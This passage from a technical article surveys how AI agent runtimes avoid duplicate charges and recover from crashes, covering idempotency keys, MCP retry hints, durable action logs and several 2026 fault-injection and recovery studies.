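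Giving GPT-5.6 Sol keys for every action cut its duplicate rate from about 36% to 0% in all four harnesses, even without the guard. With the guard and the original tools, the rate was still 28 to 29% in the commercial harnesses, though Li had predicted that the guard alone would lower it to 2% or less in each.

### Do better interfaces help other models?

LIMBO's evidence on keys comes from one set of simulated services. Wang changed the tools in a different benchmark and tested Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model did the same task twice with the same fault, once with a weaker interface and once with a stronger one.

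The stronger interface gave each action an identity and rules that made it safe to repeat after a lost reply. Duplicates fell by 56.9 percentage points over 72 matched pairs, with a 95% interval of 38 to 76 points. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

Another comparison tested cases where a record changes or the agent loses its permission after it plans an action but before it carries it out. Unsafe changes fell by 50 points with rules that refuse the action in these cases. Tools can prevent more than duplicates if they check an action's conditions at the moment it takes effect.

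Wang also let agents verify results when the tool had reported the wrong outcome. Incorrect final claims fell by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve, because it had already avoided these claims by reporting more cautiously. This fits LIMBO's finding that the choice of model matters most when evidence is available, since a careful model needs less help to use it.

These effects are large partly because Wang designed every workload to trigger the failure that the stronger interface addresses, so they don't show how much a typical agent would gain. The pattern was the same in a small replication with SQLite, a real database program, where the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes and the stronger ones produced none.

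### What real services promise about keys

Real services often guarantee less than the proof assumes, and their rules differ. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes two sets of rules. In v1, the older version of its API, Stripe saves the first response once it has begun to carry out a request, even if that response is a 500 error, and returns it whenever the same key arrives again.

An agent that repeats its request until it receives a confirmation could therefore get stuck. If the charge fails inside Stripe and Stripe saves a 500 as the response, every repeat with the same key returns that 500, and the customer never pays. In the newer version, v2, Stripe tries to complete the failed work when the agent repeats the request, which is closer to what the proof requires.

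An agent that receives a saved 500 should not immediately retry with a new key, because the charge may have gone through. Stripe's *Error handling* tells developers to find out what happened to the first request before sending another.

Keys also expire. In API v1, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and a request that reuses the key once it is deleted counts as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises repeating a request that hit a connection failure with the same key and parameters for up to 24 hours, then stopping and investigating.

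Chargebee recognises an idempotency key for only 30 minutes. That may be too short for a late commit if the service checks the key only when it processes the request. For example, the agent's repeat could charge the card at second 31, the key could expire half an hour later, and the original request could then charge the card again. With LIMBO's variable delays, just over a quarter of late requests would arrive after 30 minutes. An agent needs to know how long a key lasts just as much as how far a query can lag.

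Advice on how to create keys also varies. Stripe suggests a random identifier. Amazon Web Services' guidance for agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request. It warns against timestamps and against random identifiers created at the time of the retry, because either would give the retry a different key from the original request.

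A random key works if the harness creates it before the first attempt and stores it. A key computed from a request's content changes if the model rewords the request, so for agents it is safer to compute the key from details that identify the intended action, such as the workflow, the type of action and the invoice number.

AWS also recommends keeping a store of earlier results. Before acting, the software looks up the key and returns the stored result if the action has already succeeded. But if a payment service charges a card and its reply is lost, the store has no record of the success, so the software would charge the card again. AWS further advises passing the key on to outside services, which prevents the second charge only if the service accepts keys.

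### What MCP says about repeats

MCP lets a server use the label "idempotentHint" to mark a tool as safe to call again with the same arguments, rather than requiring tools to accept keys. The hint is false by default, so a client should assume that repeating a call may do harm (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many servers provide no hints.

A client that trusts the server can use the hint to decide whether to retry after a failure, but the hint is not a guarantee. Other clients must treat it as untrusted. The same post distinguishes hints from contracts. If safety depends on a hint being true, the software that carries out or authorises the call should provide the guarantee.

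The hint also only marks a tool as safe to repeat. To make a charge safe to repeat, the tool needs a key, and the client needs to know which argument carries it.

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, which had linked a client's successive requests (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client an explicit handle to send back. Wang notes that the revised protocol still doesn't generally determine whether repeating a call repeats its effect.

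Clients now also repeat calls in normal operation. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* describes how a tool can stop partway to request a confirmation or a missing detail, after which the client sends the original call again with the answer. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires the second request to have a different message identifier, so that identifier cannot serve as an idempotency key. A billing tool that charged the card before asking would need another way to recognise the second call.

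Li proposes three additions to protocols such as MCP: a standard argument for idempotency keys, a declared query for checking whether each action took effect, and published limits on how long query results can lag and how long requests can stay in progress. The evidence is strongest for the first, because keys alone removed most duplicates. The other two matter most for tools that cannot accept a key, where a query helps only if the agent knows when the result is final.

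## Why is preventing duplicates not the same as recovering?

An idempotency key stops a second charge, but it doesn't help an agent that has lost its record of the first. Suppose the harness sends the 40-dollar charge with a random key at second 0, and the service charges the card at second 1. At second 2, the agent's process crashes before writing anything to disk. When it restarts a minute later, the key, the confirmation and the conversation with the model are gone.

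The customer has paid 40 dollars once, so a test that counts duplicates passes. But the agent still has to notify the finance team, and it cannot truthfully tell them that the invoice is paid. If it charges the card again with a new key, the customer pays 80 dollars. If it assumes that the charge went through, it will be wrong whenever the crash came before the charge.

A key computed from the invoice number would be easier to recover, because the restarted software could compute it again. The software would still have to determine that it had been charging invoice 1042, and resend the request before the service deleted the key.

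Wang tested these two needs separately. After a brief interruption, agents recovered if they could resume the original call under its old identity, and removing that ability ended recovery in all 72 matched pairs. When the process lost its state, recovery depended on a copy stored outside the process, and removing that copy also ended recovery in every case. Each workload isolated one failure, so the results do not show that either feature is enough for every crash.

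### What to write down before sending the charge

Databases deal with crashes by writing an intended change to disk before making it. An agent's runtime, the part of the harness that carries out its actions, can do the same in five steps:

1. **Reserve the action.** The runtime writes a log entry with the customer, the amount and a lasting identity, such as "charge invoice 1042".
2. **Mark it in flight.** It updates the entry just before sending the request.
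3. **Send it with a stable key.** It computes the key from the stored entry, so any later repeat carries the same one.
4. **Record completion.** When the confirmation arrives, it stores the result and closes the entry.
5. **Reconcile after a crash.** It finds every unfinished entry and queries the billing service about it.

The order matters. If the runtime wrote its first entry after sending the request, a crash between the two would leave no record of the charge. If it closed the entry before sending the request, a crash would leave an unpaid invoice that looks paid. With the order above, an "in flight" entry doesn't show whether the customer paid, but it identifies the charge to ask about.

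*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists the same rule, logging every call with a side effect before running it, among 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make. Joshi tested the rule with scripted model responses in only one harness, which Joshi had built.

Xu's full runtime computes the key as a hash, a short code derived from the action's identity and content. Resending the stored request therefore produces the original key, while a request rewritten by the model might produce a different one.

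### Yes, no and unknown

When the runtime queries the billing service about an unfinished charge, it needs to allow for three answers.

| Answer | What the runtime can safely do |
|---|---|
| Yes, the charge took effect | Close the entry and let the agent notify the finance team |
| No, it did not | Send the stored request again with its original key |
| Unknown | Leave the entry open and pass it to a person |

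Even if the service says the charge didn't happen, or returns an empty list of charges after a timeout, the original charge may still go through later. Without an idempotency key, the runtime can therefore repeat the charge safely only if the service guarantees that it has stopped working on the original.

The old process can also send late requests. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, describes a log entry for an action that the runtime has claimed but not yet sent. That entry does not prove that nothing was sent, because the process that claimed the action may still be running. A restarted runtime should therefore make sure that the old process has stopped. KedgeFlow's implementation does not yet provide complete crash recovery, and its list of dangerous moments comes from reading the code rather than from crash tests.

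*Agent libOS* (2026), another runtime design, has a rule for the third answer. A missing reply, a timeout or a dead process never counts as evidence that an action did not happen. If the runtime may have started sending the request, the outcome stays unknown until a receipt or another agreed check settles it.

Even a "yes" from the service may confirm only that it accepted the request. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services should instead confirm when an effect has become permanent and visible. Otherwise, the runtime could close the entry for a charge that is still in a queue and later fails.

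### What happened when parts of the runtime were missing

Xu's November 2026 fault-injection study gives the most direct evidence on what these parts contribute. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux, replaying 96 stored responses from two language models to 24 constructed cases. A separate record at the target listed every effect, so Xu could compare that record with the runtime's log.

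The full runtime had all five parts. Three simpler versions neither reserved actions in a durable log nor recognised repeated requests. Xu made two more versions by removing parts from the full runtime. The counts below were the same on both platforms. The totals differ because some faults did not apply to every comparison or could not be confirmed.

| Version | Repeated effects | Effects with no final log entry |
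|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 |
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full runtime without the action record | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

Like the full runtime, the version without the action record never repeated an effect, because it still sent stable keys and the target honoured them. But its log had no final entry for any of the 170 effects, and it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full runtime recovered in all 300. Xu removed the reservation, the in-flight mark, the completion step and the check for earlier requests together, so the result does not show which of them matters most.

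Removing only reconciliation also caused no duplicates. But after each of 100 crashes that followed an effect, this version could not determine whether the effect had happened. Its log contained the action, but the runtime never queried the target, which had the information needed to tell whether the action had taken effect.

Xu's supplement on lost and delayed replies also shows that preventing duplicates does not guarantee recovery. Each simpler version repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials, against 0 of 100 for the full runtime. The version without reconciliation again repeated nothing, but it left the outcome ambiguous in every trial with a result (100 on Linux and 99 on Windows). The full runtime resolved all of them.

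### What this protection costs

The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version (3.0 compared with 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 compared with 318.8 on Linux). On Windows, it added about 91 milliseconds to the median delay and 1.3 seconds to the 95th-percentile delay. The increase in the median would hardly affect an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model, so the slowdown probably matters most to companies that run many agents on one machine.

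A failure in the runtime's own record-keeping can also leave an action unresolved. The runtime does not close an entry until it has stored tamper-evident evidence of the result. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. The runtime stores the evidence only after sending the action, so a full disk could leave a batch of completed charges marked as unfinished.

Xu calls the choice between stopping and continuing in this situation a policy decision. For the 40-dollar charge, it seems reasonable to leave the entry open and reconcile it once the disk works again. For an agent that pages a doctor, waiting for the disk may do more harm than an incomplete log would.

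No model ran during the study's trials, so they test the runtime and not an agent's judgement. The 7,513 trials reuse 24 cases, and the matching counts on Windows and Linux show that one program behaved consistently, which is weaker evidence than an independent replication. Xu also built the target, which honoured keys and could answer queries. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its code and full records are not public.

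### When a model has to do the recovering

After a crash, someone still has to decide how to finish the task. *LogAct* (2026) gives the log to a second agent. In its demonstration, an agent crashed while processing a large set of folders. The second agent read the first agent's recorded intentions, checked the output file, and finished the remaining 816 folders with faster code. The work involved computing checksums, which is harmless to repeat, so the demonstration provides little evidence about recovery when the actions are charges or emails.

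Recovery can go badly even when the agent receives an accurate error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies recorded runs in which agents wrote blocks of code to operate simulated apps. A block might add a product to a cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order. The first two changes remain, so the agent's new code has to account for them.

From a random sample of 200 such failures, Trofimov and Novikov confirmed that some changes had taken effect in 145. They could judge the recovery in 143 of these, and it did lasting harm in 30. The rate of lasting harm is 24.6% after adjusting for how they drew the sample (95% interval 15.6 to 34.4%). Nearly all the confirmed cases involve a shopping app, and most come from older or smaller models, so the rate may not apply to the strongest current agents.

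Only 20 of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. Four destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run. The other six made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. A log of past actions can't catch an order like that, because no earlier order matches it.

Trofimov and Novikov estimated how much harm a runtime could prevent by refusing any call whose content matched an earlier successful one. This rule would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. But it would also have matched necessary calls in 30 runs, for instance when an agent had cleared the cart and needed to add the same product again. A runtime must therefore identify which intended action a call belongs to, and the call's content alone is not always enough to do that.

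### Holding actions back, or undoing them

Trofimov and Novikov point to an older alternative, holding back changes until the whole block has succeeded. Several agent runtimes do something similar, or return to an earlier state when work goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that the ability to undo earlier work is rare, and the ability to undo effects in outside systems is rarer.

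*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups related actions into a transaction, a set that should take effect together or not at all. Its runtime handles each action according to whether it can be undone. It could make the 40-dollar charge at once and refund it if a later step failed. It would hold the email to the finance team until the rest of the transaction was ready, and meanwhile report to the agent that the email was queued.

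In 500 trials where the surrounding work failed and an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A method that compensates for mistakes afterwards sent 400, because nobody can unsend an email. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the emails, 300 of the 500 went out.

Holding back the email only postpones the problem, because the reply can still go missing when Atomix sends the message. Mohammadi and colleagues exclude effects that a service commits before Atomix has recorded them, and report them as unresolved when they are detected. Their crash tests also show that a system can avoid duplicates without finishing the work. None of the 200 trials produced a duplicate, but in the 100 trials where the process crashed before the action ran, the action never happened.

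*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes files in a private copy and holds outside actions in an "outbox" until the runtime has checked the whole task. If a crash occurs after Cordon has sent an action, it resends the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it records the action for an audit or for compensation, such as a refund. This avoids a second charge, for example, but a person may have to find out whether the first one went through. In the rollback tests, the agent was able to continue in all 15 trials, but those tests restored files, not the records of an outside service.

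*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. It restores the agent's conversation and files, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. For calls made before that point, it reuses the logged replies instead of repeating the calls.

A charge made after that point is more dangerous. If the agent charges the card at step 20 and then rewinds to step 10, the customer has still paid, but the restored conversation has no record of the charge. The agent keeps its own summary of the abandoned attempt, but if that summary leaves out the charge, the agent may well reach step 20 again and charge another 40 dollars.
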